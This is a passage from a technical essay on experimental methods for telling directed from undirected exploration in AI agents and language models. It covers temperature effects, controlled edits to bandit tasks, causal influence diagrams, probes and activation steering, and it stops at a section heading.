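A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It applies the softmax rule to its scores for the possible next tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero it always takes the highest-scoring token (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses a temperature of zero to isolate what it calls the model's "deliberate" exploration. That word is too strong, since an agent that chooses by serial number would behave the same way at a temperature of zero.

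Taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable choice. Suppose a model begins its reasoning in one of three ways. The first has a 40% probability and always leads to the unfamiliar machine, while the other two have a 30% probability each and always lead to the known one. With ordinary sampling, the model pulls the unfamiliar machine 40% of the time, but at a temperature of zero it does so every time. The experimenter should therefore report the sampled rate alongside the result at temperature zero.

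A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical runs either. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so that any remaining variation would come from sources other than sampling. One such source is rounding error, which depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order can change with how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, but the reasoning models ran at their default settings, so some of their variation may be sampling noise.

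Sampling may also contribute little to a fitted noise scale. Zhang and colleagues ran three language models without extended reasoning at low, default and high temperatures, and the fitted parameters did not change significantly. The estimates overlapped, but temperature could still have had a small effect. Even so, much of the apparent noise may have come from the models responding consistently to details that the formula left out.

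### Changing details that shouldn't matter

The experimenter can look for such responses by changing parts of the history that give no information about which machine is better. Sanborn and colleagues give an example from studies in which people estimate the number of dots on a screen. Researchers often randomize the size and position of the dots so that neither is a reliable clue, but people still use them to some extent, which makes their estimates more variable.

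For an agent, the experimenter could change a machine's name, serial number or the side it appears on. If a machine's payout rate is fixed, the experimenter could also change the order of past payouts, since 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 provide the same evidence. With a recurrent network, the experimenter should feed in the altered history and let the network compute its own hidden state, because editing the state directly may create one that the network would never reach. For language models, Rabanser and colleagues used five paraphrases of each instruction and also changed the format of the data. Most models succeeded about as often after the format changes, but some were much more sensitive than others to the paraphrases. The study measured success rather than exploration, but the same changes would work for measuring exploration.

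The experimenter can then compare the disagreement rate for exact repetitions with the rate for histories that differ only in irrelevant details. In the table below, those details are serial numbers and sides, which change at random. A disagreement means that the agent pulls the unfamiliar machine in one run but not in the other.

| Agent | Exact repetition | Irrelevant details changed |
|---|---|---|
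| Softmax (τ = 0.1) | 39% | 39% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses by serial number | 0% | 39% |
| Always starts on the right | 0% | 50% |
| Planner | 0% | 0% |

The difference between the columns equals 2Var(p), where the variance is now across the altered histories. The agents that choose by serial number or side appear to have made a settled decision when the situation is repeated exactly, but changing the details shows that their choice is arbitrary.

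A detail that is irrelevant in the test may have mattered in the agent's training. If the left-hand machine was usually better then, a preference for the left is reasonable. Similarly, an agent that gives more weight to recent payouts will respond to their order, which makes sense if payout rates drifted during training. The experimenter should therefore check whether the choices follow a pattern. An agent that consistently favours the machine with the better recent payout has a learning rule, though possibly the wrong one for this task. If its choice changes with each rewording in no consistent direction, nothing it knows about the machines can explain the change.

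An agent with zero disagreement in both columns could still be making a mistake. A fixed sweep would get the same zeros as the planner, and so would an agent that always credits payouts to the wrong machine. A high disagreement rate doesn't show that exploration is undirected either. The Thompson sampler's first pulls disagree 50% of the time, the maximum for independent choices, but that rate falls to zero when the coin machine replaces the unfamiliar one, while the softmax agent's rate stays at 39%.

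## Changing what is unknown while holding reward fixed

Replacing the unfamiliar machine with the coin machine changes whether there is anything to learn, but the next pull still has an expected reward of 0.5. An experimenter can make several other edits that change what the agent doesn't know, or how it could use that information, without changing the expected immediate reward. Directed exploration should respond to at least some of these edits in predictable ways, while undirected exploration should continue at the same rate. The agent's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas Rentschler and Roberts compared agents trained under different conditions.

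### Why the experimenter has to intervene

Watching more runs of the original task may never reveal what an agent is responding to. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a T-shaped maze that has a reward pill at the end of either the left or the right corridor. Agent A trained only in mazes where the pill was on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes like those agent A trained in, both agents went left in 99.6% of runs when the pill was on the left.

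The experimenters then set the pill's position independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time, but agent A did so only 54% of the time, because it had been following the floor. In their notation, the first test measures P(left | pill left) and the second measures P(left | do(pill left)), where "do" means that the experimenters set the pill's position themselves, breaking its usual connection with the floor.

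Another of their tests is closer to the problem of costly exploration. An agent has to reach a reward behind a door and needs a key only if the door is closed. One agent had trained with both open and closed doors, and the other only with closed doors, so for it the key had always been useful. When the experimenters closed the door, both agents picked up the key in 99.8% of runs. When they opened it, the first agent picked up the key in 51% of runs and the second in 99.6%. The first agent's choice depended on the door, though it still often collected a key it didn't need.

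Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that can rewind a run, change the world, the agent's memory or the random seed, and continue from there. For the two-machine example, an experimenter could start two branches from the same point, one with the unfamiliar machine and the other with the coin machine. Déletang and colleagues ran their tests in small gridworlds and didn't examine information-seeking. They report estimates from 1,000 runs without confidence intervals. They also warn that finding the right hypothesis can take a lot of work, since a confounding feature is rarely as easy to spot as the colour of a floor.

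### The edits and their predictions

Suppose ten pulls remain and the experimenter records whether the agent's first pull goes to the unfamiliar machine.

The agent has nothing to learn from the coin machine. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a noisy television that is already on from one that the agent switches on by pressing a button. The coin machine resembles the television with a button because it shows the agent nothing until the agent pulls. The same is true of the unfamiliar machine, so the two machines are a good match.

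Researchers have run similar tests on agents that were still training. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a noisy television in one room of a gridworld and compared a goal-seeking algorithm, SGCRL, with PPO+RND, which adds a novelty bonus. The television lowered their success rates by similar amounts, about 8% for SGCRL and 11% for PPO+RND, but PPO+RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room. A closer match to the coin-machine test would compare how long the same agent stayed in that room when it held the television and when it held something learnable.

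An agent can fail the coin-machine test and still be trying to learn. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) simulated agents that had to distinguish chance variation in payouts from real changes in a machine's average. One agent couldn't recognise chance variation, so it attributed nearly all the variability to real changes. It explored the machines with the most chance variation 2.6 times as often as an agent that could tell the two apart. Its exploration was misdirected, but it still depended on what the agent believed was unknown.

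The experimenter can also remove the uncertainty beforehand, but telling the agent what the unfamiliar machine pays is a poor control because it also changes the expected reward. If the softmax agent learns that the machine pays 0, its rate of choosing that machine falls from 27% to 0.2%, which looks just like the loss of a reason to explore. If it learns that the machine pays 1, the rate rises to 98%. The average over both answers is 49%, so telling the softmax agent the answer appears to make it explore more, while the planner's rate falls from 100% to 50%. A better control keeps the expected reward fixed by substituting a machine that the agent knows will always pay exactly 0.5.

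Another solution is to tell the agent that a screen will show what the unfamiliar machine pays after the first pull, whichever machine it chooses. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. Here the outcome is learning what the unfamiliar machine pays. The first pull still has an expected reward of 0.6 on the known machine and 0.5 on the unfamiliar one, but the agent no longer has to give up 0.1 to get the information. Starting with the known machine now earns an expected 0.6 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8, compared with 7.7 for starting with the unfamiliar one, so the planner starts with the known machine.

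The experimenter can offer the known machine, the unfamiliar machine and a coin machine, then swap the positions of the last two. A directed agent should follow the unfamiliar machine to its new position. In tasks with many unknowns, the experimenter can measure how much each action narrows them down. *EnvLunch* (2026) did this with language model agents by counting the tables of hidden codes still consistent with what the agent had seen. The agent's uncertainty, measured as the base-2 logarithm of that count, fell from 6 bits to 0 as the agent identified the codes. Two versions of a four-billion-parameter model took a similar number of actions but reduced this uncertainty by substantially different amounts, so counting exploratory actions would have missed the difference.

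Information can also arrive too late to use, as it does on the last pull. The experimenter can also keep all ten pulls but delay the display of each payout by d further pulls. Trying the unfamiliar machine first then gains 0.2(9 − d) − 0.1 over staying with the known one. This is 0.1 with a delay of eight pulls and −0.1 with a delay of nine, so the planner should explore in the first case but not the second, even though the expected immediate reward is the same in both.

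Hiding the payouts altogether has the same effect on the planner, provided the agent knows about it in advance. The machine still pays, but the agent never sees how much. With a recurrent network that takes its last reward as an input, the experimenter can't simply enter a zero, because the network would read it as a payout of 0. It needs a separate signal for "hidden", and it must have learned what that signal means. (Deleting a language model's history would also hide past payouts, but it would remove everything else the agent had learned in the task.)

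Finally, the experimenter can charge a one-off fee for the first pull of the unfamiliar machine. The fee changes immediate reward, so even an undirected agent may respond to it. The test is whether the fee an agent will accept depends on how much it could gain from what it learns. With N pulls left, the planner accepts any fee below 0.2(N − 1) − 0.1, which is 0.1 with two pulls left and 1.7 with ten. The softmax agent responds to the fee in the same way with two pulls left as with ten.

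Before criticising an agent for not looking, the experimenter should work out the penalty at which looking stops being worthwhile. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) penalises agents for the tokens they use. Under one rule, an agent tried twice to answer a question by reasoning alone, and searched only if the answers disagreed. The rule saved 3,451 tokens compared with always searching, but the two attempts used 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. Its success rate was also 1.87 points lower. With a penalty of half a point of success per thousand tokens, the rule scored 1.25 points lower overall than always searching.

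The table gives the probability that each agent's first pull is on the unfamiliar machine or its replacement. The softmax agent uses expected immediate reward with τ = 0.1, and the bonus agent uses θ = 1.

| Edit | Softmax | Uncertainty bonus | Thompson sampling | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ten pulls left | 27% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Coin machine instead | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Machine known to pay 0.5 instead | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
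| Unknown moved elsewhere (three machines) | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Last pull | 27% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Payouts hidden | 27% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Answer promised after the first pull | 27% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Fee of 0.2, two pulls left | 5% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Fee of 0.2, ten pulls left | 5% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With three machines, the softmax agent pulls the machine in the original position 21% of the time both before and after the swap.

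### What the last pull adds

The agent with an uncertainty bonus and the planner respond the same way to the coin machine, to the machine that always pays 0.5 and to a change in where the unknown is. They differ on the last pull, when, of the two, only the bonus agent still explores. An experimenter who used only the last pull would wrongly group the bonus agent with the softmax agent, since neither changes its rate of exploration on that pull. The coin machine shows that the bonus agent's exploration is directed, and the last pull shows that it doesn't plan using the value of information.

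For this comparison, a network needs the horizon as an input. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, used a binary value to distinguish long games from short ones in the Horizon Task.

An agent can respond correctly to the last pull without planning. Suppose its bonus is θ = 0.4(N − 1), where N is the number of pulls left. The bonus disappears on the last pull, and for any other N the agent accepts the same fees as the planner. But with ten pulls left, it still tries the unfamiliar machine when it has been promised the answer for free, and the planner doesn't. The agent also differs from the planner when it knows that only a quarter of the unfamiliar machines pay 1. With four pulls left, the bonus leads it to try one, although staying with the known machine has a higher expected total. Testing with a promised answer is therefore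 a particularly useful addition to testing the last pull.

### Estimating how much exploration is directed

Real agents will rarely produce rates as clear as those in the table. As an invented illustration, suppose an agent probes, meaning that it tries the costly machine, in 70 of 200 runs when there is something to learn and in 20 of 200 runs with the coin machine. The rates are 35% and 10%, a difference of 25 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of this difference is

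√(0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.040

The 95% interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.040, or about 17 to 33 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

The agent probes 10% of the time even when there is nothing to learn, so that much of its probing is undirected. The 10% is an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. If undirected probing is equally common when there is something to learn, about 20 of the 70 probes would have happened anyway, though we can't tell from the experiment which ones.

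Subtracting the rates assumes that the two sources of probing add up, but they might overlap, so that on some runs the agent would have probed for either reason. If the sources act independently and the undirected one produces a probe 10% of the time, the directed one must produce a probe 28% of the time for the total to be 35%, since 1 − 0.90 × 0.72 is about 0.35. The experimenter should report both observed rates so that readers can make either calculation.

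Branching from the same starting points can make the estimate a little more precise. Suppose the agent probes in both branches of 15 pairs, only with the unfamiliar machine in 55, and only with the coin machine in 5. The totals are still 70 and 20, but analysing them as pairs narrows the interval to about 18 to 32 points. Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. The experimenter would need about 700 independent runs in each condition to detect a true difference between 15% and 10% four times out of five.

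The difference also includes the effect of anything else that distinguishes the two machines. If the unfamiliar machines are always red and the coin machines always blue, the agent may prefer red, much as agent A followed the floor. If the agent has seen the same coin machine in hundreds of games but each unfamiliar machine is new, it may prefer novelty. The experimenter can give every machine a new serial number and change what the colours mean between games, demonstrating their meanings at the start of each game.

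### When a perfect agent has a reason to look

Before running a test, an experimenter can check on paper that an edit removes the agent's reason to look for information. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) provides a method based on causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram represents a task as variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities (the rewards the agent tries to maximise), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent sees the first variable before deciding.

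An observation is material if the best possible expected utility would be lower without it. A variable has value of information if it would be material once the agent could see it. This definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), calls value of information an observation incentive.

Suppose the agent has made its first pull and now has one more choice. The two versions of the task look like this.

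```
Unfamiliar machine

machine type → payout seen → later choice → later reward
machine type → later reward

Coin machine

first flip → payout seen → later choice → later reward
second flip → later reward
```

The payout can be worth seeing only if some path connects it to the later reward and the agent's choice and other observations don't block that path. Under the formal rule, called d-separation, a known variable B blocks a path that runs through it in one direction (A → B → C) or branches out from it (A ← B → C). If two arrows meet at B (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless B, or something that B affects, is known.

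With the coin machine, the only path from the payout to the later reward runs through the later choice. That choice is treated as known when checking whether the payout gives any further information about the reward, so the path is blocked and the payout has no value of information, whatever the numbers are. With the unfamiliar machine, there is a second path, payout seen ← machine type → later reward, which is open because the agent doesn't otherwise know the machine's type.

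Everitt and colleagues prove that this criterion is sound and complete for a single decision. If every path is blocked, the variable can't have value of information. An open path means that the variable has positive value in some task with the same diagram, but it may not in the task at hand. When the known machine pays 0.6, seeing the payout raises the expected reward of the next pull from 0.6 to 0.8. If the known machine paid 1, the diagram would be the same, but seeing the payout wouldn't raise the expected reward.

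The diagram also shows how the edits differ. The coin machine removes the connection between what the agent saw and what it will earn later. Hiding the payout removes the arrow from the payout to the later choice, and on the last pull there is no later choice. The promised answer adds an arrow from the machine's type to the later choice. The type is then known, which blocks the path that made the payout useful. A fee changes no arrows, so the experimenter needs numbers to predict its effect.

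The agent decides whether to probe before it makes the decision that uses the result, so the full task has two decisions. One way to analyse the first pull alone is to fix the rule for the second decision, for example "keep the machine if it paid 1". *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives the first complete criterion for tasks with several decisions. It applies to "soluble" diagrams, which are roughly those where the agent can work out its decisions one at a time.

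An ideal agent would have these incentives in a given task, but a trained agent may not follow them. An agent can also respond to a variable without having a reason to observe it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high schools. An applicant's race affects which school they attended, so every optimal predictor responds indirectly to race, although seeing race would add nothing to the prediction. Likewise, an agent that changes its probing when a machine's colour changes has responded to the colour, but it may have no use for what the machine would reveal.

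### Edits the agent has never met

An edit may take the agent outside its training tasks, where its choices can change because it no longer behaves competently. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. The agent collected the reward in about 99% of runs when it was in the south, but in only 23% when they moved it to the north. An agent trained only on ten-pull games could respond just as badly to a one-pull game. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, warn that a strategy optimised by meta-reinforcement learning for one lifetime may not carry over to others.

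Editing a prompt can also change more than the experimenter intended. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 would translate French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make it. Applied naively, their behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because its response changed once that outcome was guaranteed. GPT-4 more likely refused because the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

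The best way to test whether unfamiliarity explains the change in behavior is to add a sham edit, which changes the task's appearance just as much but leaves the value of looking the same. If the real edit promises to reveal what the machine on offer pays, the sham edit could promise to reveal what a machine in another room pays. Suppose the agent probes 35% of the time with no promise, 33% with the sham promise and 10% with the real one. Unfamiliarity would then explain little of the drop. If the sham edit also lowered the rate to 10%, the experimenter would have learned nothing about information-seeking. The experimenter should also check that the agent still performs well in the edited task when no exploration is needed, for example by choosing a machine known to pay 0.6 over one known to pay 0.5.

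### When nothing changes

If an agent's rate stays the same, it may lack an ability that directed exploration requires, such as telling the coin machine from the unfamiliar one, remembering what a machine paid, or connecting an early answer with later choices. The experimenter can test these abilities separately by forcing the agent to pull a machine and letting it see a payout of 1. A competent agent should stay with the unfamiliar machine, because it will keep paying 1, but should leave the coin machine for the known one. If the agent does both but still never probes on its own, it isn't failing to explore because it can't understand or use the answer.

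Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use the same idea to separate what a model can do from what it does. They asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height, and separately tested how well the models could estimate a single height. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 estimated heights reasonably well on their own but much worse as part of a larger task, often because they took too few measurements. Their score is

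(actual reward − random reward)/(reward with full use of abilities − random reward)

In the two-machine example with ten pulls, choosing at random on every pull earns 5.5 and the planner earns 7.7. An agent that has the planner's abilities but never explores earns 6.0, so it scores 0.5/2.2, or about 0.23. The score shows that the agent isn't using an ability it has, but it can't replace the edits, because the agent with a right-hand habit scores 1.0 whenever the unfamiliar machine is on the right. Counting measurements has a similar problem, since a language model may measure repeatedly only because it is stuck in a loop.

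An unchanged rate can also mean that exploring was never worthwhile. In Lange and Sprekeler's task, one machine always pays 0, and the other's average payout is drawn from a bell curve centred on −1. If the second machine's payouts vary too much or the game is too short, the best policy is never to try it. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points, near the boundary where trying the second machine becomes worthwhile. Some networks explored and others never did, so a null result from one network may be weak evidence about the training method.

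### Habits that pass the test

An agent trained on the edits may have learned a separate habit for each. It could avoid machines labelled as coins, avoid unfamiliar machines when the counter shows one pull left, and otherwise try whatever is new. Its column in the table would match the planner's for those edits, though the agent might not represent uncertainty at all.

Psychologists have faced this problem in the two-step task, where a first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and either place can give a reward. The task was meant to reveal whether a subject plans ahead, but Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that strategies without planning can look like planning under some conditions. For instance, a subject can learn to choose left whenever rewards have recently come from one particular place.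 *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a version in which the places that the first choices usually lead to are occasionally swapped. This breaks the lasting connection between where rewards appear and which first choice is best, which the habit relies on, while a planner can still adapt.

The remedy here is to hold some edits out of training. An experimenter could train the agent with coin machines and different horizons, but wait until the test to promise it an answer or hide a payout. Ward and colleagues discuss a video-game agent that shows why this matters. It had trained on levels of CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right, and it seemed to be trying to collect the coin. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. An agent trained with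 coins in many positions went to the coin wherever it was.

Using many different edits has some theoretical support. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret stays within a bound over a large enough set of changes to that environment. An agent that had only learned a separate habit for each training edit couldn't meet that bound. But half a dozen edits to a slot-machine task fall far short of the set the theorem requires, and an agent could model its environment without calculating what an answer is worth.

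An agent is less likely to pass the test by habit if the edits are held out of training, but it is more likely to be confused by the unfamiliar task. Holding out new combinations of familiar features, instead of new features, reduces this problem. For example, the agent could train with even odds at every horizon, and with one-in-four odds only when there are ten pulls left. The test would then pair one-in-four odds with three to six pulls left. The agent has met all these horizons and odds before, but only an agent that combines them correctly will start probing at five pulls. If it switches there, confusion is unlikely to explain it, because a confused agent would have no reason to do so. If it doesn't, the experimenter still has to find out whether it was confused, lacked some ability or was following a habit.

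## Looking for uncertainty inside the agent

Behavioural tests may not distinguish an agent that keeps a running estimate of how little it knows about each machine from one that has only learned when to pull. An experimenter may be able to tell whether the agent keeps such an estimate by examining its network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. The experimenter can then change those numbers to see whether the estimate affects what the agent does.

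### Reading a quantity with a probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. In the two-machine example, the experimenter could record a network's hidden state before each pull in thousands of games. The label for each state would be the correct uncertainty about the unfamiliar machine's average, which is 0.5 before the first pull and 0 afterwards. The experimenter would train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state, then test it on new games.

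A high score would mean little here, because the label only records whether the agent has pulled the machine yet. Coin machines help, because there is no uncertainty about their averages even before the agent tries them. But a flexible probe could still work out uncertainty from the pull count and the machine's type, even if the network never does. A simple probe, such as a weighted sum of the activations, therefore gives more convincing evidence than a complicated one.

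Even then, a successful reading shows only that the information is present. A recurrent network's hidden state can retain traces of past actions and payouts that don't affect its choices. The softmax agent could hold a readable record of what it has tried and still choose the unfamiliar machine and the coin machine equally often.

### Comparing a network with an ideal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, asked whether meta-trained networks internally track the same information as an ideal Bayesian agent. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for them to calculate the optimal solution. For a bandit whose machines give a reward of 1 or 0, an ideal agent needs to remember only the wins and losses on each machine. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like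 the ideal agents, but the comparison on the bandits used total reward, which misses any difference in choices that doesn't change the total.

To compare the agents' internal states, Mikulik and colleagues gave both agents the same history and trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's. They measured how close each translated state was to the real one and whether it led to the same outputs. Translating from the trained agent to the ideal agent worked well on both measures, but translating in the other direction often led to different outputs. They suspect that the trained agent stores more of the history than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the ideal agent in the same state but may leave the trained agent in two different states, and a translation from the ideal agent's state can't determine which of the two is correct.

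The untrained networks' states often translated about as well as those of the trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network tends to give each input history its own memory state. A probe might therefore recover wins and losses from a network that has learned nothing, so an experimenter should also run the probe on an untrained copy.

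A Bayesian agent also acts in new situations as if it knew the odds, which *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) calls being ambiguity-neutral. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in a language model. They used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. The researchers fitted a model of the player's changing beliefs and compared it with activations from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model. In one example game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. With high reasoning effort, the activations moved from the region associated with choosing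 C to the one for A and stayed there from round 14. With low effort, they stayed near C, as the fitted model predicted.

Guiomar and colleagues call this evidence correlational and suggest interventions as a next step. Their probes decoded which button the model was choosing, not how unsure it was. Because pressing a button neither adds nor subtracts reward, the game measures information gathering that requires no sacrifice of reward.

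### Changing the activations

An experimenter can intervene by setting some activations to zero (ablation), replacing them with activations recorded in another situation (patching), or adding a fixed direction to them (steering). In the two-machine example, the unfamiliar machine and the machine known to pay 0.5 have the same expected reward, so the difference between the network's average states when it faces each of them is a candidate direction for uncertainty.

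Suppose the experimenter subtracts this direction while the agent faces the unfamiliar machine, and this removes the agent's uncertainty without changing the reward it expects. The bonus agent's score for that machine drops from 1.0 to 0.5, so the agent switches to the known machine. The softmax agent still pulls the unfamiliar machine 27% of the time. Adding the direction while the bonus agent faces the machine that always pays 0.5 should make it try that machine.

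An edit can also change behaviour by damaging the agent. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied models playing *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine known elements to discover new ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations through units of which few are active at once. In Llama-3.1-70B, the unit most correlated with uncertainty had a correlation of 0.73. Setting this unit to zero made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few valid ones to analyse. The unit was clearly important for something, but this result doesn't show that it was important for exploration.

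The measure of uncertainty was √(log T/(t + 1)), where T is the number of trials and t is how often the model has used an element. The unit may therefore have tracked how often the model had used each element. A second unit tracked "empowerment", which measures how many further discoveries an element makes possible. Setting that unit to zero had the more specific effect of reducing the model's already small reliance on empowerment.

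### Steering a model's uncertainty

Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, tried to make a language model explore more. Their main model, Mixtral-8x7B, chose between two buttons with noisy rewards. It soon committed to one button, even when both gave an average reward of 100. Raising the sampling temperature barely changed this before the model stopped producing valid choices.

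They then built a steering direction from the model's own games. At each step they generated 25 responses and calculated the entropy h of the resulting choices. The direction is

u = Σ h(z − z̄) / Σ h

where z is the activation just before a choice, z̄ is its average over that game, and the sums run over all steps and games. Steps where the model was more divided between the buttons therefore count for more. Adding a multiple of u to a middle layer while the model wrote its response raised the entropy of its choices far more than temperature did. A shuffled version of u, with the same numbers in a different order, had no effect. A direction built from the button game also worked when the prompt described slot machines.

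The steered model wrote more about "variance" and "uncertainty", but stated intentions are weak evidence of exploration. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated intent to explore was unrelated to how novel their choices were.

Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model represents uncertainty over its actions. The shuffled control supports this, but being unsure which button to press is different from being unsure what a button pays, and entropy can't distinguish the two. With ten pulls left, the planner is certain to try the unfamiliar machine, so its choice has zero entropy, as does the choice of an agent certain to avoid that machine.

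More noise would also raise entropy. If steering doubled the softmax agent's temperature to 0.2, the agent would pull the unfamiliar machine 38% of the time instead of 27%. It would pull the coin machine 38% of the time too, and its rate of pulling an unfamiliar machine that has already paid 0 would rise from 0.2% to 5%. A better test would offer one button that the model has pressed twenty times and another that it has pressed twice, with the same average payout so far. Steering that only adds noise would leave the choices evenly split, while steering that increases directed exploration would favour the less-known button, even after the buttons swap places.

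*U-Space* (2026) steers a model along separate directions for four categories of uncertainty, including ambiguity. Studies of exploration would need one direction for reducible uncertainty and another for chance variation.

"Exploration" can also have a looser meaning in steering experiments. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to list animals. They found directions that made the models switch categories more or less often, for example from farm animals to sea animals. They call these switches exploration, but the models gave up no reward and had no unknown payout to learn about.

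### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, asked how well an agent's actions fit the information inside it. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a 9 × 9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the value of each situation from the agent's choices.

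Write Q(s, a) for the value of the situation that action a leads to from state s, and E for the average over the estimated belief about s. Okcu and colleagues split the agent's expected regret into two parts:

R = max E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)]

I = E[max Q(s, b)] − max E[Q(s, b)]

Here a is the action the agent took, and each maximum is over all available actions b. R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent lost by not taking the best action given its belief. I is the value of perfect state information, the gain from learning the true state before acting.

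On the last pull in the two-machine example, the best action given the agent's belief is to pull the known machine, with an expected reward of 0.6. Knowing the unfamiliar machine's type first would raise the expected reward to 0.8, so I is 0.2. An agent that pulls the unfamiliar machine has an R of 0.1 and a total regret of 0.3. With ten pulls left, the calculation should use long-run totals. These are 7.7 for trying the unfamiliar machine first, 7.5 for waiting one pull before trying it, and 8.0 for knowing its type in advance. The planner tries the unfamiliar machine first, and that pull has an R of 0 and an I of 0.3. Using immediate rewards would wrongly count the pull as a failure to act on the planner's beliefs.

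For 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues compared the action the model gave straight from the prompt with the one it gave after reasoning. The "new states" in the table were not in the probes' training data.

| | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap (R) | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information (I) | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
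| Expected regret (R + I) | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

After reasoning, the model's actions matched the decoded belief better, although that belief had become vaguer. But the rise in I may reflect the probes more than the model, because the probe's accuracy in finding the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% even though the whole grid was still in the prompt. The estimated values are also uncertain. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices among four moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, and Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets separately, so they may not be on the same scale.

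Their interventions showed a large difference between text and activations. When they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model assigned an average probability of 60% to 67% to the action from the transplanted reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the action from the original decision. Adding a single sentence that endorsed the model's second choice usually switched its preference. This still worked 62.5% of the time when the model assigned at least 95% probability to the action it would eventually take.

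Editing activations had much less effect. A probe on the activations from the last 12 or so tokens of reasoning could predict how settled the model's choice was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But steering those activations towards a particular action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random vector of equal size. Replacing the entire 12-token state with one from another decision produced the intended action in 20.8% of cases.

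This is good evidence that a quantity can be readable from a model's activations yet of little use for changing its behaviour, but the comparison is uneven. The transplanted text could cover most of the reasoning, while the activation edits covered only its last few tokens. The probe also measured how settled the choice was, whereas the edits were meant to change which action the model chose. Okcu and colleagues caution that the information may still affect the action in ways their edits didn't reach, and they had no steering direction already known to work on this model.

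None of this tests exploration, because the model could see the whole grid. Okcu and colleagues followed the set-up of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used full visibility partly to remove any trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The agent in that paper still made unnecessary moves. In grids with a key but no door, it collected the useless key in 17% of runs. An experimenter could study exploration by hiding part of the grid and checking whether the agent makes longer detours to look at the hidden part when I is higher.

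### Which internal results would settle the question

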